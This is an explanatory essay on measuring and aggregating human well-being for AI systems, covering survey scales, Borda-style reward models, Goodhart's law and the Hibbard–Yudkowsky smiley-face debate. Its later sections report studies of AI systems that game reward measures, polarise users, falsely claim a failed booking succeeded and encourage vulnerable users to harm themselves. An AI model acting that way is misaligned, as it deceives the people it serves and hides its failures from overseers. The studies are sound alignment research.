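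How quickly people answer a survey question can indicate how happy or unhappy they are. People well past the line between "happy" and "unhappy" should answer faster than people close to it. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, confirmed this with about 8,000 online participants. They could then tell which of two groups was more satisfied with work or social life without assuming that satisfaction within each group follows a bell curve. For happiness with life overall, the method worked for some pairs of groups and failed for others. It also needs questions with only two possible answers, since the researchers could not rank any groups when they offered three.

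In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked about 1,100 British and American adults to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then move sliders along a line to show how far apart those numbers had seemed. They measured the unevenness of this spacing as the spread of the gaps divided by the largest possible spread, so 0 means even steps and 1 means a single jump takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17. They then re-ran some 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. A plausible degree of unevenness could reverse the direction of about a quarter of the estimates, and allowing any spacing raised the figure to about 60%. Precise estimates were far less likely to reverse than imprecise ones.

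Bond and Lang are right about the logic, but their conclusion is too pessimistic for most well-measured differences. Relative sizes are less reliable. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that unemployment reliably goes with lower well-being and income with higher, but that the amount of income needed to make up for losing a job varies a great deal with the assumed spacing between answers on the scale. This may not matter to a researcher who only needs the direction, but a city choosing between a bus route and a clinic needs to know which does more good per pound, and the scale is least reliable on that question. Lang would rather watch indicators such as suicide, longevity and environmental damage. Bond, quoted by Medical Xpress (2019), thinks several measures are better than one but concedes that a single summary score is "a really seductive thing".

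### Clicks and ratings

Clicks avoid many of these problems because the platform records them without asking users anything or relying on their memory of how they felt. But a click shows only that an item seemed worth opening. The user decides before reading the article, so the click reflects the headline and the alternatives on the screen more than the article itself. Time spent is also ambiguous, since two hours a night could mean a compulsion or a long talk with a sister overseas. Ognibene, Wilkens and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms*, note that the hours someone spends connected are not enough to identify addiction, which also depends on how the person behaves.

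A thumbs-up expresses a judgement, but it may be hard to tell what the user was judging. Suppose a resident asks the city's assistant when the last number 14 leaves, and it correctly replies that the route no longer exists. She might press thumbs-up because the answer was clear, or thumbs-down because she is angry with the council. Most likely she will press nothing, as users of Meta's chatbot nearly always did. Ratings are most informative in narrow comparisons, such as which of two answers to the same question the same person prefers. They provide very little information about whether her week is going well.

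### Errors that a bigger sample leaves in place

More data reduces random error but doesn't correct for differences between the people in the data and everyone else. Suppose a fifth of a city's 100,000 residents use its chat service and would rate their mood at 7 on average, while the rest would average 5. The true average is 5.4, but the chat logs will give 7 even if the city collects millions of messages. A random survey of 1,000 residents, if they all answered, would usually be within about 0.15 of the true average.

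In practice, not everyone answers. The Gallup respondents in Jaidka and colleagues' study were older and wealthier than Americans in general, while the Twitter users were younger and more urban. Statisticians correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and when Jaidka and colleagues did so, their correlations changed by no more than 0.10. This suggests that imbalances in age, gender, income and education had little effect on the results, but weighting can't correct the bias if contented people are more likely to post than others of the same age and income. All of these maps also depend on tweets with a location, which are only 1–2% of the total.

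What people express in public also differs from what they feel. Someone who posts is addressing an audience, and may be joking, consoling a friend or keeping up appearances. People in a grieving town might often post the word "love", and a depressed man might post nothing. Iacus and colleagues say their index measures how readily people express well-being online, not how many of them have it. Deliberate distortion adds to the problem.

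Language and culture cause errors that affect particular groups. Jaidka and colleagues point out that Asian Americans tend to value calm feelings over excited ones, so a measure based on emotional words may score their contentment as a lack of happiness. Their own study covered only English posts, although millions of people in the United States post in Spanish. Errors like these don't cancel out in a national average, because they consistently raise or lower the apparent happiness of the same people.

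Some researchers hope to fill such gaps by having a language model answer for people no survey has reached. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this on 64,000 people in 64 countries in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*. They gave four models each person's profile, including income, health, education and country, and asked them to predict that person's life satisfaction. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, a far simpler statistical method. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other answers from the same survey, but the difference still matters because 0.4 points is roughly the effect of losing a job or getting married.

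The models were least accurate for the least satisfied people. They also understated the differences between countries. After accounting for people's circumstances, other countries actually ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point either way. They gave too much weight to education, which people write about a great deal, and too little to how free a person felt. Giving the models research findings from under-represented countries reduced the errors considerably but didn't eliminate them.

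The four models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, and current ones may well make smaller errors. But a better model would still predict the resident's answer from what people like her have said before. If the council cancels her bus tomorrow, her simulated answer will change only if someone gives the model this information, and the new answer will still be a guess about her reaction.

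## What averaging does when people disagree

Even if the city could measure each person's feelings perfectly, it would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose the council owns an empty bus depot and can turn it into a late-night music venue (A), a car park (C), or the same car park with fewer spaces (B). It asks 100 residents to rate each option from 0 to 10. Fifty-five of them love live music, and the other 45 live next door and need to sleep.

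| Option | Rating by 55 residents | Rating by 45 residents | Mean | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, music venue | 10 | 1 | 5.95 | 0.55 |
| C, car park | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.725 |
| B, smaller car park | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.225 |

The venue has the highest mean rating, since 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 5.95. A councillor who saw only that figure would not know that 45 people had rated the venue at 1. A majority vote also favours the venue, because 55 residents put it first.

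The Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an option wins against a randomly drawn rival, produces a different winner. Everyone prefers C to B, and 45% prefer C to A, so C scores (1 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.725. A scores 0.55 because 55% of residents prefer it to each rival, so the city gets C, a car park that nobody rated above 4.

Now suppose the council drops B, which nobody ranked first. No resident has changed her mind, but C's score falls to 0.45 because it no longer gets easy wins over B. A stays at 0.55, so the city gets a music venue.

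Many people would think the car park is the fairer choice anyway, because everyone can put up with it. But the Borda score favours it based only on the order in which each person ranks the options, not on how much the venue would disturb the neighbours' sleep. If the 45 neighbours had rated the venue at 2.9 instead of 1, every Borda score would be the same. The scores would also be the same if the 55 music lovers had rated it at 4.1 instead of 10, although the venue's mean rating would then be only about 2.7.

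### Why a reward model ranks answers by Borda score

This matters for AI because the standard way of training a reward model produces the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues set out the theorem. Take a single prompt, and let *D* be the distribution from which developers draw answers for people to compare. Let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of the population that prefers answer *y* to answer *z*. The Borda score of *y* is then

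$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over rivals *z* drawn from *D*. Training looks for the scores *r* that make the following error as small as possible:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

Here σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) is the Bradley–Terry formula, the one RLHF uses to turn score gaps into predicted shares. The error is large when the model gives a low probability to choices that people often make. If *r*\* stands for the best-fitting scores, then for any two answers *y* and *y*′

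$$r^*(y) > r^*(y') \iff \text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y')$$

At the best fit, a small change to any one answer's score can't reduce the error. The effect of such a change is proportional to the gap between the answer's predicted average win rate and its real one, so that gap must be zero. The real average win rate is the Borda score. The predicted win rate of an answer with score *t* is the average of σ(*t* − *r*\*(*z*)) over its rivals, which rises whenever *t* rises. An answer with a higher score therefore has a higher Borda score, and vice versa.

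If A, B and C were three answers from a chatbot, the fitted scores would be about 0.15 for A, −0.84 for B and 0.68 for C. The model would then predict that 63% of people prefer C to A, when 45% do. With only one score per answer, it can't match the preferences for all three pairs, so it matches each answer's average win rate.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the core of this result in 1929 for ranking tournament players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). An and Du point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that developers end up with this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to weigh people's views.

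The theorem describes an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are less flexible, because changing one answer's score also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted model can, for some populations, give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. Data cleaning can also change the rule. Many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. In the ideal case, the model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first again. This step replaces the car park with the music venue, even if an engineer regards it as removing noise.

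The next stage of training widens the winner's lead. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times *e* raised to the power β*r*, where β controls how hard the training pushes toward high scores. If the chatbot began by giving A, B and C equally often, it would give C about 55% of the time at β = 1. At β = 5, it would give C about 93% of the time, and the 55 people who would have loved A would hardly ever see it.

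Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda rewards broad acceptability over strong support, so it tends to favour compromise answers and rank polarising ones lower. Critics of the rule say this gives bland options an advantage. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job to start a bakery, some people would love a frank "yes" and others would hate it, but few would rank a list of things to consider last. The theorem is a reason to expect more of those lists, but it can't predict how many more, because that depends on which other answers people compare them with.

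### Copies and missing options

Adding the smaller car park, a slightly worse copy of C, made C win. Supporters of the venue could respond by adding a copy of A, such as the same venue with a worse sound system, which everyone would rate just below A. With all four options on the list, A scores 0.70 and C scores 0.63.

Language models produce near-duplicate answers all the time, because they express the same answer in many different ways. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that, under standard reward learning, adding a new answer can change the learned scores substantially, however similar it is to an existing one. They also ran a small demonstration with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had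 the highest average reward in the original set, but those about art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

Their solution weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-copies then split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In the Paris test, this kept the rewards for all three topics roughly stable. But somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness, and the test used simulated people with neatly separated tastes. Procaccia and colleagues say they don't know how common the problem is in practice.

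Aggregated preferences can't favor a kind of answer that annotators never see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators who would prefer a religious one can't show it. The researchers tested 21 models on everyday prompts and drew four answers at a time. On average, only 15% of these sets included an answer that leaned toward traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

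### Reasons the model can't see

The depot survey doesn't record that the 45 residents who dislike the venue live next door to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but never reaches the model trained on that feedback. It can be an annotator's identity or income, the day of the week, or the instructions she was following.

"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises American high school students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never find out how they could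 afford college. Mentioning the grant has a higher average benefit than leaving it out, because it helps a few people a great deal and barely inconveniences the others. But it has a lower Borda score, which measures how often people prefer an option to the alternatives, because each person's comparison counts the same no matter how much the grant matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, apart from some unusual cases, the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit when people's ratings vary around the average in the same way for every option. The depot example doesn't meet this condition, because everyone agrees about the car park while opinions of the venue differ widely. The Borda ranking can differ even when majority preference and average benefit agree on every pair of options. In the depot example, A beats B and C, and C beats B, on both measures, but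 the Borda winner is C.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues show that estimates of the average can be arbitrarily far off with only two people and two answers. Voting theorists have therefore studied how much benefit a rule based on comparisons can lose in the worst case.

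Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this effect in a public dataset in which half the comparisons reflected which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both without labels to distinguish them. The researchers then trained a model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. When they judged answers by the bottom of that range, the rate for the better of their two versions fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. A model can therefore detect that people disagree about an answer without learning why, but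 somebody still has to decide how it should handle the disagreement.

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found real disagreement in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of these cases involved differences in taste or ambiguous prompts. In one example, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which answer they preferred. Standard reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much in disputed pairs as in pairs on which everyone agreed.

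*Whose Gold?* (2026) found even more disagreement among experts. Two screened experts had rated each of 10,461 comparisons, and they disagreed on 50.1% of them. With only two votes, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the "majority" label for half the dataset depends on how the researchers break ties.

### Outvoted, diluted or placed in the middle

People who complain about the tyranny of the average can mean several different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

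Averaging can mean that the same minority keeps losing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications. A model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Someone who prefers qualifications may also be in the minority on formality and level of detail. If each of these three preferences split 60 to 40 independently, the majority's choices would suit only about 22% of people on all three, and about 6% would get the opposite of what they wanted every time. Personalisation helps here because a chatbot can be blunt with one user and careful with another, but it doesn't help when a group has to share a single decision.

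Another objection is that an average can hide severe harm to a few people. If a change to the bus timetable makes 99% of residents 0.1 points happier and 1% of them 5 points less happy, the city's mean mood rises by 0.049. More votes wouldn't fix this, because the mean already counts the harm in full. The objection is that small gains to many people shouldn't cancel out a serious loss to a few, which is a moral claim about trading one person's welfare against another's. The Borda score and majority voting are even less sensitive to this harm, because neither records how large a loss is.

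An average can also describe a position that few people hold. Nobody rated the music venue close to 5.95. Real opinion is often less divided. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among chatbot answers that expressed different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, scores clustered around the balanced answers, so the midpoint described many people reasonably well. But a substantial share leaned clearly toward each combination of values, and a chatbot that always gave the balanced answer would suit them badly.

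The mean can be the same for a divided population as for a contented one. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, both of which average 2. Multiplying people's ratings instead of adding them would favour the first answer, but this requires knowing how strongly people feel. If each person makes only one comparison, a 50–50 result could mean that nobody cares or that two camps are bitterly opposed. Under fairly mild assumptions, asking each person for a second comparison is enough to tell these apart. How long people take to choose also carries information about the strength of their preferences.

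### Whether one person's 7 is another's 7

All these means depend on people using the rating scale in the same way. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that there was no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and many economists came to agree. If the music lovers' 10 means what the neighbours would call a 6, the venue's true mean is 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.75, and the car park wins with 4. Majority voting and the Borda score avoid this problem because they don't compare how strongly different people feel.

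Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, studied how people use rating scales. They asked about 3,350 online workers to rate their lives from 0 to 100, along with things that should have looked the same to everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. People who gave higher numbers to the circles and similar items also tended to give higher numbers to their own well-being. The researchers described each person's use of the scale with a "shifter", which moves all of that person's answers up or down, and a "stretcher", which spreads them out or squeezes them together.

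People's habits in using the response scale varied considerably, and how much each person stretched the scale was largely stable when they took a second survey some weeks later. Once the researchers had allowed for scale use and random error in the answers, the measured inequality in well-being fell by more than half. The links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income hardly changed, but several of the links with anxiety did. A city could therefore learn fairly reliably which groups are satisfied with their lives and still greatly overestimate the gap between its happiest and unhappiest residents.

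Differences in how people use a rating scale affect an average less if they are unrelated to the groups being compared, because they then tend to cancel out. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that how unevenly people space the numbers on a scale was mostly unrelated to their other characteristics. Benjamin and colleagues found that demographic groups differed in how high and how widely they rated things, though the differences within each group were larger. The two studies measured different habits, so both can be right. For the city, the danger is greatest when the people who want something are also the ones who use extreme numbers.

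Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, tentatively defends the assumption that a step from 2 to 3 for one person equals a step from 5 to 6 for another. An earlier version, *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, explains that people might read a scale alike because conversation is cooperative, so survey respondents try to use the numbers in a way that others will understand. This is a plausible reason to expect rough agreement, but it is less reassuring when people know that a machine will act on their answers, because a resident who wants the venue then has a reason to say 10 regardless of how she feels.

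### The case for averaging

Defenders of the mean can point out that it gives every resident the same weight and, unlike a vote, takes account of how much people care. The venue is 6 points better than the car park for 55 people and 3 points worse for 45, so the gains total 330 points and the losses 135. A rule that ignored this difference would discard information the residents had given.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a further argument for averaging in the 1950s. Suppose you had to choose between the venue and the car park without knowing which resident you would be, with an equal chance of being any of them. The venue would have an expected rating of 5.95, and the car park a certain 4. If the ratings fully express how good each outcome is for each person, including how much they would hate a bad one, the venue is the rational choice. Someone who still prefers the car park, for fear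 of being one of the 45, either doubts that the ratings fully express this or thinks the worst-off deserve extra weight.

Averaging is also easier to accept when a city makes many decisions and different people lose each time. The neighbours who lose on the depot may win on the buses, and over the years almost everyone may do better than under a rule that always avoids offending anyone. This argument fails for a group that is in the minority on nearly every issue.

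Alternatives to the mean also have problems. Giving extra weight to the people with the most intense feelings would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, since strong feelings can also be hateful or mistaken. They consider the average a well-understood way to combine people's interests, despite its faults. They also show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares, the standard method, recovers the average even without information about why people differ. A developer convinced by the case for averaging therefore has a reason to collect ratings instead of comparisons, but would need to know whether one annotator's 7 means the same as another's.

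## How an AI system can raise the score without making people better off

Whichever rule the council uses to combine its residents' feelings, the assistant has to look for actions that raise the result. It might do this by getting the council to run a better bus service. It might also issue a notice that makes the mood model's readings too high, trick people into pressing the smiley face, or send months of messages that leave residents expecting less from their buses.

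### Choosing the highest score also chooses its errors

Suppose the assistant can word a notice about the number 14 bus in 1,000 ways, and it estimates how much each version would raise the mood score. The estimate *M* is the sum of *W*, the notice's true effect on residents' welfare, and *E*, an error:

$$M = W + E$$

Assume that *W* and *E* are independent and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the assistant picked a notice at random, the error would be as likely to be negative as positive. But it sends the notice with the highest *M*, and a notice usually needs a lucky error as well as real merit to come first. On average, the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6. Because *W* and *E* vary equally, each supplies half of that, so welfare rises by about 2.3 and the other 2.3 is error. For bell curves with any standard deviations σ, the expected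 welfare behind a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,M$$

The council would be disappointed but still better off. A perfect measure would have found a notice worth about 3.2. Searching more notices with the flawed measure would still help, since the highest-scoring of a million notices scores about 6.9 and improves welfare by about 3.4. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) uses the name "Goodhart's curse" for the way optimising a measure also selects for its errors. This effect is fairly mild when the distributions are bell curves.

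The problem gets worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Under the bell curve, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to combine 5 points of welfare with 5 of error than to be 10 points of error alone. But if the chance of a large error falls only with the cube of its size, an error of 10 is one-eighth as likely as an error of 5, while 5 points of real welfare are as rare as before. A score of 10 is then about 34,000 times more likely to be all error than to be split evenly between welfare and error.

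Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a score's errors are independent of welfare and have much heavier tails, choosing only options above a very high score yields no more welfare than choosing at random. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot doesn't prevent this. If a fault gives one reply a score of a million, a chatbot that gives this reply once in 100,000 conversations adds 10 to its average score while hardly changing its behaviour, so the penalty stays small. In the two reward models they tested, one small and one medium-sized, scores mostly looked light-tailed. Capping a mood score at 10 also limits its errors, but they can still be larger than any effect a bus notice could have on people's lives.

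El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, its highest scores can indicate worse results. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in such cases. If the measure's correlation with the goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The best tweet-based estimates of county well-being had a correlation of 0.64 with Gallup's surveys. At that correlation the formula gives a share above 100%, so by this limit any selection may do harm.

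These results mostly assume that errors are unrelated to welfare, but flattery and concealment can raise a score precisely by making people worse off. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and finds that, with light tails, optimising the score can still raise the true goal, by an amount that depends on how the errors and the goal are related. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example that goes wrong without any extreme numbers. A chatbot has three possible replies:

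| Reply | How often the chatbot gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

An engineer who checked a sample of ordinary replies would see better replies getting higher rewards and conclude that the reward model works. But training the chatbot hard enough to maximize reward would make it give the third reply every time, and average acceptability would fall from 0.743 to 0.4.

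Experiments show a similar rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true scores. As training moved a chatbot further from its starting point, the chatbot's true score rose, then fell.

Developers of commercial chatbots have encountered this problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The developers decided these predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target.

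### Hibbard's loving machines and Yudkowsky's smiley faces

Better instruments can reduce errors like these, but a powerful enough machine might manufacture whatever its instrument responds to. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued at length about this possibility.

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as innate emotional values. Human happiness would reinforce the more intelligent machines' behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness. Hibbard described the resulting emotion as unconditional love for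 all humans.

In a 2003 message that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky objected that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy such a machine, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces. He argued that the machine would seem to work while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. By the time it could produce smiles more easily without pleasing anyone, it would be too late to correct it, since a vast number of artificial smiles would outweigh its makers' frowns.

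Hibbard's most direct answer, in 2006, was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, which would not mistake a molecular drawing for a face. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

This answers only the crudest version of the objection, because a machine might describe exactly how a drawing differs from a face and still get reward for both. Similarly, making the CoastRunners program cleverer would have helped it collect more points without giving it any reason to finish the race. Hibbard needs the part of the machine that issues the reward to make the right distinctions, and intelligence in the rest of the machine doesn't guarantee that.

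In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky explains why training on examples doesn't guarantee that a machine learns the intended concept. Suppose a machine learns from photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. Countless rules sort those photographs correctly, and some of them also count a molecular smiley face as a smile. No one thought to include such a case, so the photographs don't distinguish between these rules and the right one. Which rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises. Success on the examples therefore proves little about strange new cases, although this doesn't show that a machine will generalise badly. Kwa and colleagues found a modest real example when they searched for text that a reward model would score highly. Their best result, a string that a chatbot would almost never write, scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary output.

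Yudkowsky added that even a perfect smile detector would fail, because a powerful machine could surgically fix real human faces in a permanent smile without making anyone happy. Hibbard therefore needed a better target than smiles, as well as a better detector.

Hibbard proposed long-term life satisfaction as the measure. When another member of the mailing list suggested that the machine could leave everyone's pleasure centres switched on, Hibbard (2006) replied that most people would not recognise the result as a satisfied life, because they look for activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation. The machine would recognise this too, and would count what people say as part of how they express their feelings. This deals with the drug and the pleasure centres if engineers can build a recogniser that has fully learned what people consider a good life, but whether they can was the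 point in dispute.

In 2003, Hibbard was optimistic because he expected any truly intelligent machine to enrich its simple values as a baby does. A baby first loves its mother for warmth and milk, then for much more as its understanding grows. Hibbard offered no mechanism for this in machines, however. A machine that understands families and friendship can predict smiles better, but it could still be rewarded only for smiles.

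Hibbard also tried to prevent the average from rising when unhappy people die. If nine people rate their lives at 8 and a tenth at 0, the average is 7.2, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. He would have the machine count people at the maximally unhappy value after death, which keeps the average at 7.2. The city's assistant could have a milder version of this problem, because its chat scores would improve if it annoyed its unhappiest users until they stopped using it.

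Hibbard's last main proposal, which he had published in 2004, was continual relearning. One set of processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce what it learned. Another set would learn how to behave. This meets the objection that a fixed detector becomes outdated as people change, and it lets people correct mistakes. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The machine might not need to go that far, because it could also influence the real people whose agreement it needed.

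Hibbard later worked on the related problem of machines that deceive themselves by altering their own observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposed defining a machine's goal in terms of the state of the world, as represented in a model the machine learns, rather than its observations. This gives the machine less reason to tamper with its camera, but no less reason to alter people's feelings and wants, which are part of the world.

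### Making people easier to please

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when a system can change the person who judges it. Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that says how good each outcome is. Carroll and colleagues give the person a state of mind θ that can change, with a different reward function *R*θ for each state. If a system maximises the ratings that people give at the time, its objective over *H* steps is

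$$U = R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + R_{\theta_2}(x_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_H}(x_H)$$

Here *xₜ* is the system's action and its result at step *t*, and θ*ₜ* is the person's state of mind at that step. A weekly mood score has this form because residents judge each week from whatever state of mind they have by then.

In their main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him gives a higher total by the third step, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The optimal system converts him even though he would have refused beforehand. His high ratings are genuine, because he enjoys what it shows him after he is converted.

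Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change people when doing so would lead them to give higher average ratings. Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait gets an immediate reward and disillusions users later, so a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid it.

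Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning system would discover such a strategy by itself. By their definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes different choices than it would have learned to make if its recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. Their simulated recommender offered 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. Simulated users who saw articles from the opposing side became more likely to click on articles from their own side.

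With left-wing users, the recommender first offered mostly left-wing and centrist articles to learn their preferences. It then switched to right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked, until they had become more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it didn't use the strategy on centrists because it couldn't polarise them. A much simpler program that made no attempt to polarise users got similar rewards, yet the recommender learned this strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They had built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that a system can find and exploit such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

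For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users to test whether a feed can change how people express themselves. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues reported the results in 2014. The feed hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The largest effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Many people were angry that Facebook had not asked users for specific consent.

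The researchers counted words with LIWC, so they measured what people wrote, not necessarily what they felt. The effect was so small that a crude filter seems unlikely to transform a population's mood in a week. A system that learned what affects each person and kept adjusting for years might do more, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Learning to manipulate the users who give the ratings

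A chatbot can respond to each user individually, which gives it more room to manipulate people than a filter has. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot toward the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, then used the new version in the next round.

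In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly to news of an error and couldn't see what the tool had done. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say it had made the booking or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot, which had behaved well before this training, learned to encourage them.

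Not all real users would reward such replies, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged them to harm themselves, while it gave everybody else sensible advice. In the main version, this information hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result held without such hints. An average satisfaction score would still rise, and a spot check of 20 random conversations would have about a two-thirds chance of including no vulnerable users.

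The chatbots' private reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviour. However, the researchers simulated all the users and designed the situations to reward harmful behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a system can learn manipulation from a small minority of users without anyone intending it, but not how often ordinary feedback training produces it.

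Developers are also getting better at simulating users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator built from the logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. It uses a person's last 150 interactions to predict how they will respond to a new item, and developers can train a recommender on those predictions. A recommender could learn more about changing people from a simulator that captures more accurately how they change.

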